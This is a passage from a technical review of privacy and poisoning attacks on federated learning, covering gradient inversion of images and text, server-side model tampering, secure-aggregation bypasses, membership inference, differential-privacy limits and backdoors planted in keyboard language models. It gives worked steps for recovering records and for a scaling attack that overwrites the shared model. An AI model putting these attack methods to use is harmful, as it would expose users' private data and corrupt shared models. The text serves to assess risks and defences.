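An attacker can sometimes calculate a record directly from the gradients instead of searching for it. A neuron in a network's first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds a number called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive. Let g be the rate at which the model's error changes with the neuron's output. For a record with two entries, x₁ and x₂, the gradients for the two weights are g × x₁ and g × x₂, and the gradient for the bias is g. Dividing each weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the record.

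Suppose the record describes a 30-year-old who made 5 calls. The phone sends gradients of 6 (30 × 0.2), 1 (5 × 0.2) and 0.2. The attacker divides the first two by the third and recovers the age, 30, and the number of calls, 5.

If the phone trains on two records at once, their gradients add up. For example, a 30-year-old who made 5 calls, with a g of 0.2, contributes 6, 1 and 0.2 (age times g, calls times g, and g itself). A 50-year-old who made 1 call, with a g of 0.3, contributes 15, 0.3 and 0.3. The totals are 21, 1.3 and 0.5. Dividing the first two totals by the third gives an age of 42 and 2.6 calls, which matches neither person. Separating these combined gradients is the hard part of gradient inversion, and attacks differ in how much extra help they assume the attacker has.

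### What different attacks assume

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, sorted the attacks into three groups and tested each on images.

| Approach | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | The update and the model | Poor for large images, large batches and complex networks |
| Generative prior | Also an image generator, similar data or an unusual network | Plausible images, but not always the real ones |
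| Altered model | Control over the model that clients receive | At least 60 of 64 images recovered exactly in the strongest attack |

An honest-but-curious server already has everything it needs to try optimisation, the search described above. The type of network made a large difference to how well the attack worked. It did worse on a single image with a 50-layer ResNet than on 64 images at once with an 18-layer ResNet. Fully trained models also leaked less than untrained ones.

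A generative prior limits the search to images that a generator can produce, so the results can look impressive without revealing much. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise, one of these attacks still produced pictures of the right kind of object, because it already had the label and a generator trained on similar photos. Another attack could recover actual images, but only from networks that use the sigmoid function, which is rare in modern designs.

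Real phones also take many training steps before they send an update, which makes inversion harder. Guo and colleagues tested this on small images using SSIM, a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical images. An attacker who ignored the extra steps scored between 0.13 and 0.23, while one who knew the client's training settings and simulated the steps scored between 0.30 and 0.53. They considered even the better reconstructions unsatisfactory and concluded that ordinary federated averaging resists this attack. The higher scores are the relevant ones for phones because the training plan comes from the server, so an attacker there would have most of those settings.

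### Images under realistic conditions

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested whether an honest-but-curious server could recover images from updates to networks that people would deploy (*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, 2025, since revised). They made the task easy for the attacker. In the main tests, each update came from one image and one training step, the attacker knew the label, and nothing hid the update.

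The researchers also strengthened the attack by isolating the client's contribution to a running average. Many networks use this average to rescale their internal values, and each client updates it and sends it back. Earlier attackers used the whole average as a clue to the client's data, although most of it came from the server's previous model. With the usual settings, ten times the new average minus nine times the old one gives the client's part exactly.

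The table shows the results for five networks trained on full-size photos.

| Network | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Some coarse shapes and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Traces of overall colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Traces of overall colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

Matching colours raise an image's SSIM score even when no object is visible, so Valadi and colleagues also judged the images by eye. Reconstruction failed on every model except Swin-T, and there too it produced only noise once the batch included a second image. It also failed on three object detectors, YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR, when clients trained them normally. Faint outlines could be recovered from YOLOv8-nano only when clients computed updates in a mode meant for running a finished model.

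The results were different for smaller images. After Valadi and colleagues adapted Swin-T and SwinV2-T to images of 32 by 32 pixels, the attack reconstructed them accurately from any starting point. Whether the attack worked on an 18-layer ResNet depended on the order of operations inside its blocks. Phones often run small models, so the results for large networks may not apply to them.

A failed attack may only mean that the attacker searched badly. To test for this, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image. At regular points, they compared the step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length. If a random step reduced the gradient distance more, the attacker had no useful direction to follow. For the object detectors in normal training, a random step reduced the distance more 88% to 97% of the time.

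For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T on small images, however, the full attack failed even though the step towards the true image nearly always won. Valadi and colleagues suggest that many different images fit those gradients about equally well. They may be right, but a better search might still succeed, so these two failures are weaker evidence of safety than the others.

The study was also limited to one target image per setting, and the researchers chose the full-size photo because Swin-T leaked it well. They excluded learned priors, although an earlier attack, GradViT, had used one to reconstruct full-size photos from vision transformers. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software and benefits if people consider federated learning safe. However, they published their code and warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones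 that leaked.

### Typed text

Phones hold a lot of typed text, and short passages leak much more easily than photos. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked transformers, the type of network used in most current language models.

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. A layer's gradient is built from the lists for the tokens in the training text. If each list were an arrow in three-dimensional space and the text had two tokens, an attacker could use the gradient to find the plane that contains both arrows. Most other tokens' arrows would stick out of that plane, so the attacker could rule those tokens out.

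An earlier attack, DAGER, checks whether each possible token lies in the plane. TIGER instead starts with a guess and gradually moves it as close to the plane as possible, using 15 layers at once. In a model that predicts the next word, each token's list depends only on the tokens before it, so TIGER can recover a passage one token at a time.

Kalikman and colleagues tested both attacks on Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The ROUGE-1 scores below measure how many tokens the reconstruction shares with the original, regardless of order. A perfect score is 100.

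| Standard deviation of noise in each gradient entry | DAGER, one passage | TIGER, one passage | TIGER, eight passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

A small amount of noise stopped DAGER, but TIGER recovered almost everything from the same noisy gradients. The failed attacks on images call for similar caution, because a stronger attack might succeed.

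More noise might still protect the data. Gemma's accuracy on a test of newly learned facts barely changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, which is ten times the largest amount that Kalikman and colleagues used against TIGER. They also didn't test the clipping that differential privacy requires, so their results don't measure how much protection a formal privacy guarantee would give.

However, noise can also make the trained model worse. For a simplified training problem, Ren and Zhang derived a limit on how far noise can move the final model from the best one, and that limit grows with the square of the noise. They propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so that the update still points in a useful direction. Their safety analysis covers only reconstruction.

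TIGER's tests differ considerably from training on a phone keyboard. The largest test on Gemma used 128 tokens, while Gboard's early next-word predictor trained on an average of 400 sentences per user. TIGER loses its signal when the number of tokens approaches the length of the model's internal lists, because the "plane" then fills the whole space. Keyboard models are far smaller than Gemma, so they would tend to reach that point with fewer tokens. Kalikman and colleagues also didn't test secure aggregation.

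But researchers are also developing attacks on larger amounts of text. *SOMP* (2026) reports that it improves most on earlier attacks when passages are long and batches are large. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack designed for updates beyond the size limit, in which one participant recovers exact sentences from other participants' combined updates. An unprotected update from a single short message is very exposed, but operators shouldn't rely on large batches to keep text private either.

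### When the server alters the model

A malicious server can prevent records from blending. In the example of the two callers, suppose the server gives a second neuron the same weights as the first but a lower bias, so that only the 50-year-old's record activates it. If the later layers weight both neurons equally, the second neuron's gradients are 15, 0.3 and 0.3. Subtracting these from the first neuron's totals of 21, 1.3 and 0.5 leaves 6, 1 and 0.2. Dividing the first two by the third gives the other record, 30 and 5.

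An attack called Robbing the Fed reconstructs training images from updates on a large scale. It adds a layer whose neurons sort the images into bins, for example by brightness. The attacker can then recover any image that is alone in its bin by subtraction. With 1,000 bins, Guo and colleagues recovered 61 of 64 full-size photos from a single batch.

The added layer is easy to notice. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes only the parameters of an existing network and lets the attacker identify which reconstructions are correct. Identifying them matters for tables of numbers, such as logs of phone use, because a person can recognise a blurred face but can't easily tell a real row of numbers from a blend of several.

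The attack divides the records into slices, as Robbing the Fed does, and then divides each occupied slice again in the next round. Between rounds, the server randomly changes the network's last layer, which changes how much each record contributes to the gradient. If every new slice holds at most one record, the attacker can rescale the new slices' totals and add them up to get the old slice's total. If two records still share a slice, their relative contributions have changed, so the rescaled totals no longer add up to the old one.

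Diana and colleagues attacked a client that held 2,048 income records. The server recovered every record exactly within 11 rounds and could confirm by round 12 that all were correct. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when the experimenters supplied the distance between records. After four rounds, the earlier attack had produced about 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart.

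This result is serious for a group of hospitals, but less so for phones. The main test assumed that the client took one training step on all its data in every round, and that the server could attack the same client repeatedly. A phone will probably join a task only once, so the server would not get the second round it needs to certify anything. The network was also simple, with three fully connected layers.

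### Getting around secure aggregation

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates, but it doesn't control which model each phone receives. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a server could exploit this by sending different models to different phones. Suppose three phones would normally send updates of 5, 7 and 3. The server sends the second and third phones models that produce an update of 0 regardless of their data. The protocol then correctly reports a total of 5, which is the first phone's private update.

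Another attack, LOKI, gives each client a customised layer so that each client's data affects a different part of the update. Adding the updates together doesn't mix those parts, so the server can still separate the clients and reconstruct their images. A 2025 attack by Shi and colleagues recovers data under secure aggregation without adding layers.

A server can also isolate one real phone's update without changing the model. It groups the phone with fake clients, subtracts their updates from the total, and can then use any of the attacks above on the remaining update.

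A public log of models, like Google's log of access policies, would expose a server that sent each phone a different model, but it wouldn't stop the server from publishing one altered model for everyone.

### Whether a phone can detect a tampered model

Guo and colleagues consider altered models impractical because clients can easily detect them. But clients have to check for them, and Diana and colleagues assume they don't. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes detection as underexplored.

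In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) built checks that a client can run itself to detect such attacks. They tested four attacks that had seemed stealthier than the early ones. In two of them, the attacker rearranges the model's weights by hand, and in the other two, the attacker trains the model to leak data. One of the latter, Geminio, lets the attacker describe the images they want in ordinary words, such as "human faces".

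The first check looks for patterns that normal training is very unlikely to produce, such as many neurons with nearly identical weights or biases in perfect order. The other checks compare the new model with the last one the client trained, looking for a jump in the model's error on the client's own data or a sudden drop in the size of its gradients.

The checks caught every attack in all 22 configurations. With 100 simulated clients, they wrongly flagged at most 0.9% of honest rounds. With ten clients, they wrongly flagged up to 33.9%, but more lenient thresholds lowered that maximum to 4.1%, and the checks still caught nearly every attack.

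The first check should also catch the attack by Diana and colleagues, because that attack gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights. Carletti and colleagues didn't test this attack, or an attacker who knew about the checks and tried to evade them. All their experiments used images.

Phones would have more trouble with the comparisons. In the tests with partial participation, 30% of clients took part in each round, so most had a fairly recent model to compare. A phone joining for the first time has no earlier model, so Carletti and colleagues have it use a randomly initialised one. But an honest, well-trained model might also have much smaller gradients than a random one and set off a false alarm. Both checks would also be slower on a phone. On a powerful data-centre processor, comparing errors added 1.4 to 3.1 seconds with two standard image networks, and the gradient check took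 longer.

In the published procedure, a client that finds a suspicious weight pattern stops training and notifies the server, even though the server is the suspected attacker. A zero-trust design would need to send that warning to an independent party. The checks also can't protect against a dishonest operator who writes the app that runs them.

### The Swedish hospital pilot

How regulators assess these attacks can decide whether a project goes ahead. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) reviewed the project and reported in 2023 that the locally trained model weights might contain sensitive information. IMY considered gradient inversion difficult but thought the attack could still reveal another participant's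 private information. The project was not extended.

By IMY's reasoning, an organisation can't assume an update is free of personal data just because the original records stayed where they were. This also applies to phones, although the review concerned the particular conditions of a pilot between two known institutions.

According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish position has since shifted towards treating federated learning as a way to share data responsibly, provided that each project has a proper risk assessment. They base this on a 2026 government inquiry into privacy technology in public administration, not on a new decision by IMY on the same facts.

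Later experiments wouldn't settle the hospital case. The pilot used tables of patient data, and Valadi and colleagues say their reassuring results for images may not apply to other kinds of data. Diana and colleagues recovered entire tables, but only with a server that tampered with the model. A regulator would need to know who ran the server, what the participants could check and whether anything hid their individual updates.

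## Experiments on what a compromised phone can infer about other users

A compromised phone receives much less information than the server. It gets only the global model, which combines every phone's update, and never another phone's individual update. But an attacker can study the global model while following the protocol exactly, so the server has no unusual behavior to detect. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the sum of the updates.

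### Subtracting one model from the next

The attacker saves each copy of the global model and compares it with the next. In the earlier averaging example, three phones with 100, 300 and 600 training examples moved a parameter from 1.50 to 1.73. Suppose the attacker controls the phone with 100 training examples, which sent an update of +0.2.

1. Subtracting 1.50 from 1.73 gives the average update, 0.23.
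2. Multiplying by the total number of examples, 1,000, gives 230. The attacker has to know or guess this total.
3. Subtracting the attacker's own contribution, 100 × 0.2 = 20, leaves 210.

The other two phones contributed 210 between them, and the attacker can't tell that this consists of −30 and 240. If there had been only one other phone, the remainder would have been its private update. When c clients count equally, G is their average update and Gₐ is the attacker's own, the average of the others is

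(cG − Gₐ) / (c − 1)

One person is harder to find in a larger cohort. If phones' updates vary randomly by similar amounts, the variations partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of phones. In a cohort of 10, the other nine phones' combined variation is about three times as large as one person's. In a cohort of 6,500, which Google used for its English keyboard model, it is about 81 times as large, so one person stands out about 27 times less than in the cohort of 10.

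Large cohorts do less to hide rare words. In some language models, the parameters for an unusual name change only if someone typed it, and one person in 6,500 is enough. Without added noise, the attacker learns that somebody typed the name, but not who.

The attacker also needs successive models, which a single phone will rarely receive. An attacker with many compromised phones or fake clients could collect more models. In Gboard's newer system, phones upload encrypted data and don't train the model, so an attacker can compare only finished models.

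### Membership, traits and memorised text

Membership inference means working out whether a given record or person was in the training data. It does harm when taking part reveals something private, for example if a model was trained only on the phones of people with a certain illness. The attacker must already have the record or know which person to check for.

Property inference reveals a trait of other users' data, possibly one unrelated to the model's purpose. For example, a model that sorts photos by gender might reveal that a particular person appears in someone's album. Text extraction recovers actual text from the data, such as an address the model has memorised.

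A useful model always reveals something about the population it was trained on. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr therefore counted as a privacy leak only what an attacker couldn't have learned from a model trained on other people from the same population.

### Early experiments with a few participants

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes the first well-known attack by a participant. The attack used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another judges them. The attacker trained a private image generator, with the shared model as the judge, until the model assigned the generated images to the victim's class. The attacker also trained a local copy of the shared model on those images under a false label, then uploaded the resulting parameters. The victim's device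 then had to learn finer details to tell the two classes apart, and those details improved the attacker's next images.

In the largest test, 40 honest participants each held photos of one person's face, and the attacker held none. The attacker's generator still produced a good likeness of a victim. Record-level differential privacy didn't prevent this, but the settings were extremely loose, with an ε of 10 or 100 for each shared parameter. Under a much tighter setting, the attack failed because the model didn't learn anything.

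Hitaj and colleagues overstated their result when they concluded that collaborative learning was "fundamentally broken". Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that the generated images resembled the victim's photos because every photo in that class showed the same face. If the class had been "women", the generator would have produced a generic female face that didn't reveal whose photos were in the training data.

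Melis and colleagues tried to infer traits that the model was not trained to predict. Their attacker computed updates from photos with and without the trait, trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart, and applied it to the other participants' combined update. When participants shared an update after every small batch, the attack on face photos still had an AUC of around 0.8 with 12 participants, but it got worse with more. On written reviews, it could still recognise some authors among 30 participants, probably from their unusual combinations of words.

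Federated averaging gave the attacker less information. In tests with three and five participants, the attack detected two people's faces but failed on two others, even though the person in question appeared in 80% of one participant's photos. A successful attack doesn't identify whose album the face is in, but the attacker may be able to infer this from other information, such as the face first appearing just after a new participant joins.

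The membership test used the parameters for individual words or places. If every place in a person's location history appeared in the update, the attacker guessed that the history was in the training data. With one other participant, 99% of these guesses were correct when each update covered 100 histories, but only 62% were correct when each covered 2,000, because updates that large included most places anyway.

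Nasr and colleagues instead used the size of the gradient, which tends to be unusually small for records used in training because training reduces the model's error on them. With two participants, an attacker who took part in training was 89.0% accurate at identifying which images from a standard set of small images had been used. With five participants, accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker could do better by deliberately increasing the model's error on a target record. If another participant had that record, that participant's next round of training would sharply reduce the error again. With four participants, this method raised accuracy on hospital records from 62.4% to 66.4%.

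These attackers had large advantages. In the image tests, the attacker already knew 15,000 of the training images and used them to learn how to recognize others. The same participants also trained on the same data up to 300 times, whereas Google's English keyboard model used each phone's data in eight rounds at most.

### Recovering text from language models

The strongest client-side result so far is from November 2026. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* describes an attacker who follows the protocol, subtracts successive models and then works through what remains:

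1. The attacker lists the words whose parameters changed.
2. A search program builds likely sentences from those words, guided by the gradients and by the language model's own sense of what sounds natural.
3. For each sentence, the attacker calculates the gradient it would have produced and checks whether that gradient is present in the combined update.
4. The attacker subtracts the confirmed sentences and searches again, because the remaining ones are now easier to see.

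In a test with four clients, each holding 32 short sentences from film reviews, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly. The first pass found 51, and repeated subtraction found the other 49. The attack also recovered names, phone numbers and a mention of a doctor's appointment from a collection of company emails.

The attack's success depended mostly on the total number of sentences across all clients. It recovered 41% to 43% of 512 very short sentences, whether 64 clients held eight each or four clients held 128 each. Recovery approached zero as the total grew. If 6,500 phones each had 400 sentences, the average for Gboard's early predictor, a single round would combine 2.6 million sentences.

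The model's design also affects the attack. Small models made for phones often use the same parameters to read a word and to predict it, so nearly every word's parameters change in each round, and the attacker can't identify the words in users' text just by listing which parameters changed. On GPT-2, which has this design but also differs in other ways, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, 19 of them wrong. It found none when eight clients held 64 sentences each.

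Clipping alone did not affect the attack, while every amount of added noise the researchers tried reduced exact recovery to zero. That is encouraging, but a stronger attack might still succeed. Noise also stopped the DAGER attack on single updates, until the stronger TIGER attack worked despite it.

An attacker can also query the finished model instead of doing the subtraction. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, simulated five institutions training language models on Chinese legal documents. The attacker took passages that came just before personal details in its own documents, fed them to the shared model and recorded what the model wrote next. It was trying to extract 8,870 names, addresses, birthdays and other details that only the victim held. About a million queries extracted 23% of them from one model, and about 45 million extracted 56.6%.

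The 56.6% greatly overstates what federated training leaked. In one comparison, the trained model produced 2,483 details, but the same model had produced 1,801 of them before any federated training. The original model also produced 518 that the trained one didn't, so training raised the total by only 164. When Hu and colleagues replaced the labelled personal details in the training data with asterisks, the number recovered fell only from 2,034 to 2,017.

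The researchers suggest that the original models had already seen the documents, and they found similar recovery rates in two models whose earlier training didn't include Chinese legal texts. But they counted an output as a success if it began with one of the victim's details, even if the attacker couldn't connect it to the right person. A million generated birthdays will include many real ones by chance. The study is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning makes models memorise some additional details, but it doesn't establish how many.

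Both experiments used much smaller cohorts than Google's. Other recent work concentrates on attacks by the server. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026), for example, mainly considers an honest-but-curious server that tries to tell whether a given client trained on a given text.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

User-level differential privacy limits all these attacks on an individual, even by an attacker who sees every intermediate model and knows everyone else's data. For membership inference, the definition gives

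true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The true-positive rate is the share of participants whom the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-participants whom the attacker mistakes for participants. Security researchers look at the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is low, because an attacker who labels half the population as participants learns little about anyone.

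Google's new English keyboard model has an ε of about 4.7, and the old one has an ε of about 8.3. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the formula limits the new model's true-positive rate to 110 × 0.1%, or 11%. For the old model, it gives 4,024 × 0.1%, or about 400%, so it sets no limit.

The old model is less exposed than that, and the bell-curve comparison that Pillutla and colleagues described gives a tighter limit. For a zCDP of ρ, the attacker must distinguish two bell curves whose centres are √(2ρ) standard deviations apart, which is 0.66 for the new model and 1.13 for the old one. To wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-participants, the attacker must set the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the centre of the non-participants' curve, and very little of the participants' curve lies beyond that point.

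| English keyboard model | ε | Limit from the formula | Limit from the bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4.7 | 11% | 0.7% |
| Old | 8.3 | None | 2.5% |

If an attacker tests 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom took part in training the new model, then at this threshold the attacker wrongly identifies 99 people as participants and correctly identifies at most about seven.

When Melis and colleagues tried user-level differential privacy with up to 30 participants, the model failed to learn, and they judged that the method needs thousands of participants. This is a problem for zero trust because NIST's model fits a company that manages its own phones better than it fits the general public. A company with 200 phones has small cohorts, so one employee's update is easier to isolate and the noise added for privacy reduces accuracy more.

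### Measuring leakage with planted clients

A proof gives an upper limit on leakage, and an audit looks for a lower one by attacking the system. The auditor plants made-up data, called canaries, and measures how reliably an attack can tell which canaries took part. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) rearranges the inequality above to turn the result into a minimum value for ε:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

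If an attack finds 5% of the canaries that took part and wrongly flags 0.1% of those that didn't, ε is at least ln(50), or about 3.9. The auditor must also allow for chance, since a few lucky guesses can make a low false-positive rate look even lower. If the audited minimum is higher than the proven maximum, either the proof or the software has a mistake.

Early privacy audits had to train a model thousands of times, which is impractical with people's phones. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) presents an audit that needs only a single training run. It adds canary clients that each send an update in a random direction. In a model with a million parameters, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.001 away from zero. If the canary updates have an average cosine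 of 0.003 with the final model, the model contains a detectable trace of those updates.

When little noise was added, Andrew and colleagues estimated a high ε for an attacker who saw every intermediate update and a far lower ε for one who saw only the final model. The first attacker resembles someone with a compromised phone in every round, while the second is closer to someone who has only the finished keyboard.

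A low estimate doesn't prove safety, because a better attack may reveal more leakage. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports minimum values several times higher than earlier ones using more memorable canaries, although the gain was less consistent when ε was as low as 1. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes another improvement, which adds up each canary's traces over all of training and suits the correlated noise that phones need.

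The proven limit is not always pessimistic. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that, in central training, audits of DP-SGD have come within about 30% of the proven ε under a broad range of assumptions. The first of these audits gave the attacker complete control over the canary's gradient, far more than a phone thief would have. Audits are useful for finding bugs and comparing designs, but an operator should base privacy promises on the proof.

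### Secrets that a group shares

Differential privacy hides what each person contributes, but Ponomareva and colleagues write that it is also meant to preserve overall trends in the data. If most employees of a company type the code name of an unannounced product, a keyboard model trained on their phones may still learn to suggest it. Anyone with a copy of the model could then discover the name, and removing any one employee's data would make almost no difference.

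The guarantee weakens quickly as more people share a secret, because the zCDP value for a group grows with the square of its size. For Google's new English model, the value is 0.215 for one person and 21.5 for a group of ten. At 21.5, the proof does not rule out an attacker who can tell correctly, more than 99.9% of the time, whether the group's data was included.

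## Experiments on poisoning by compromised and fake phones

A phone that takes part in training can change the global model as well as study it. Poisoning means changing the model to corrupt it. Under zero trust, an update is a request to modify software that many other phones will run, but plain federated averaging applies every update without checking its contents.

### How one phone can control the average

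In a cohort of 6,500 equally weighted phones, the server divides each update by 6,500 before adding it to the model, so an honest phone has very little influence. A compromised or fake phone can cancel the division by multiplying its update by 6,500 before sending it. For example, to lower a parameter by 2, it sends −13,000.

An attacker can do this for every parameter at once and so choose where the model ends up. Write w for the current model, w* for the model the attacker wants and n for the number of phones. The attacker sends n(w* − w), and the server computes

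w(new) = w + [n(w* − w) + sum of the other updates] / n = w* + (sum of the other updates) / n

Late in training, honest updates are small and partly cancel, so the new model is almost exactly the attacker's. This is the scaling attack.

A hostile phone can also skew the average by lying about how many examples it has. In the earlier averaging example, three phones had 100, 300 and 600 examples, and the second and third sent −0.1 and +0.4. Suppose the first is hostile and sends −1. With its true count, the average is (−100 − 30 + 240)/1,000 = +0.11, so the attack fails to push the parameter down. If it claims 99,100 examples, the average is (−99,100 − 30 + 240)/100,000, or about −0.99. Secure aggregation makes either trick harder to trace.

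### False data, forged updates and backdoors

In data poisoning, the attacker feeds false examples to a phone's ordinary training software. In model poisoning, the attacker takes control of that software and writes the update directly. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no false example can produce a gradient of 50, but an attacker who writes the update directly can put any number in it.

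Data poisoning is weaker than model poisoning, but it needs much less access. It also gets past attestation, because the phone is running genuine software. In Gboard's newer system, a compromised phone can carry out data poisoning but not model poisoning, because phones upload training examples and never send model updates. Model poisoning is still possible where phones do the training themselves, as they do for suggested replies in Google Messages.

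An untargeted poisoning attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, while a backdoor causes a chosen error only on chosen inputs. An untargeted attack on a malware detector might produce so many false alarms that people switch it off. A backdoor could make the detector pass any app that contains a certain harmless-looking feature but work normally on everything else. The attacker would then add that feature to new malware.

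The effect of poisoning on a model that verifies a phone's owner depends on the model's design. In FedUV, every phone runs the same model but compares the output with its own secret string. A backdoor that turned one sound into one fixed output couldn't unlock every phone, because the strings are too far apart for one output to match them all. An untargeted attack could do more harm, because if it made the model worse at recognising owners, phones would have to set lower thresholds to let their owners in, which would also let in more impostors.

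### The dispute over how many clients are hostile

Early researchers assumed very powerful attackers. In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues argued that a single hostile client could stop plain averaging from producing a useful model. Other researchers then designed averaging rules to resist hostile clients, and attacks to beat those rules. They usually simulated 50 to 100 clients that all joined every round. Up to 25% of clients were hostile in leading attack papers, and up to 50% in defence papers. Gálvez and colleagues also let the attacker control half the clients when they tested their malware detector, LiM.

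Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, replied that an attacker controlling 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would have to control 250 million phones. They considered 0.1% of clients a realistic maximum for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each phone.

Their largest simulation used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. They split 3,400 people's writing into 34,000 clients, then trained for 500 rounds with 50 clients per round. For data poisoning, they mislabeled images and added noisy copies until each hostile client had 20,000 false examples, compared with about 20 real ones for an average honest client. For model poisoning, they trained the model in reverse to increase its error. They then multiplied the update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰, when attacking plain averaging.

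According to the paper's introduction, with plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients cut accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and model poisoning by 0.01% cut it to 73.4%. But the results section gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, so the exact losses are uncertain.

Simple defences did much better. With norm bounding, which shrinks oversized updates, even 1% hostile clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. Two more complicated rules, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, gave similar results. The researchers also ran a test of 5,000 rounds, as many as in Google's comparison of its English keyboard models. In this test, 0.1% of clients carried out model poisoning, ten times the share the researchers considered realistic. Accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, and it fell by somewhat less than 5 points with norm bounding, a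 modest loss for an attack that large.

### Best round or last round

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but this is much less reassuring than it sounds because of how they measured accuracy.

At 0.01%, only about three of the 34,000 simulated clients were hostile. With 50 clients per round, one of them took part in about one round in 200, so the chance of at least one forged update during the 500 rounds was roughly nine in ten. The researchers acknowledge that a single forged update stops plain averaging from learning anything further. But the 73.4% accuracy they report is the highest the model reached in any round, including those before the first forged update, and the model was probably useless by the end of training.

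An operator that saves and tests every version could go back to the best one, so the measure isn't meaningless. But it depends on small cohorts. With 6,500 phones per round and the same 0.01% hostile, the chance that a round includes at least one hostile phone is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^6,500 ≈ 48%

The first forged update would probably arrive in the first or second round, and restoring an earlier copy of the model wouldn't help much if about half of all rounds were poisoned. The researchers found that model poisoning did more damage to plain averaging when cohorts were larger, although they tested cohorts far smaller than Google's.

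This problem doesn't affect their norm-bounding results in the same way, because norm bounding prevents a single forged update from overwriting the model. They therefore have much better evidence that a simple defence protects large federations than that no defence is needed.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. They argued that these attacks are a serious commercial threat because they affect every user and are hard to notice. For example, a company whose model is 80% accurate may never learn that it could have reached 85%.

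That reasoning suits a keyboard better than a threat detector, because a malware author gains much more from a detector that misses their own malware than from one that is slightly worse at everything.

Backdoors also seem to need fewer resources. Shejwalkar and colleagues review an experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues in which one hostile client made a model misclassify a single chosen example every time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used scaled updates to plant a backdoor in a next-word predictor, which then made the chosen error more than 90% of the time. Both experiments attacked plain averaging, but Wang and colleagues planted backdoors on unusual inputs despite leading defences. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that simple label flipping was enough, although it fails as an untargeted attack even without a defence.

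Rare inputs are easier to corrupt because few honest phones have examples of them. Suppose ten hostile phones in a cohort of 6,500 train a keyboard model to suggest a false continuation for a phrase. Honest phones outnumber the attackers 130 to one if 1,300 of them also typed the phrase, but the attackers have a five-to-one majority if only two did. Averaging over 6,500 phones still makes each round's change small, but few honest updates counteract it. New malware is also rare, so a malware detector is exposed to this attack on the inputs that matter most.

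Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the damage. In the earlier example of 100,000 apps, 100 were malicious and the detector caught 95 of them. If a backdoor made it miss all 100, its accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A reported accuracy loss of "under one point" therefore can't rule out a failure like this.

### The price of fake and compromised clients

Compromising real phones is hard, but an attacker may be able to create fake ones easily. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the two approaches and added a hybrid, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients and uses their data to make a larger number of fakes more convincing.

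They tested untargeted model poisoning on FEMNIST, with 3,400 clients, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, with 1,000. The server picked 25 clients per round. The table gives the results under norm bounding when about 5% of all clients were hostile. The loose limit allowed updates of length up to 2.0, and the tight limit up to 0.5.

| Data | Hostile clients | Cost | Points lost, loose limit | Points lost, tight limit |
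|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 179 fake | $179 | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| Handwriting | 4 compromised, 175 fake | $400 | 1.84 | 0.89 |
| Handwriting | 170 compromised | $17,000 | 3.03 | 2.34 |
| Photos | 53 fake | $53 | 44.13 | 7.80 |
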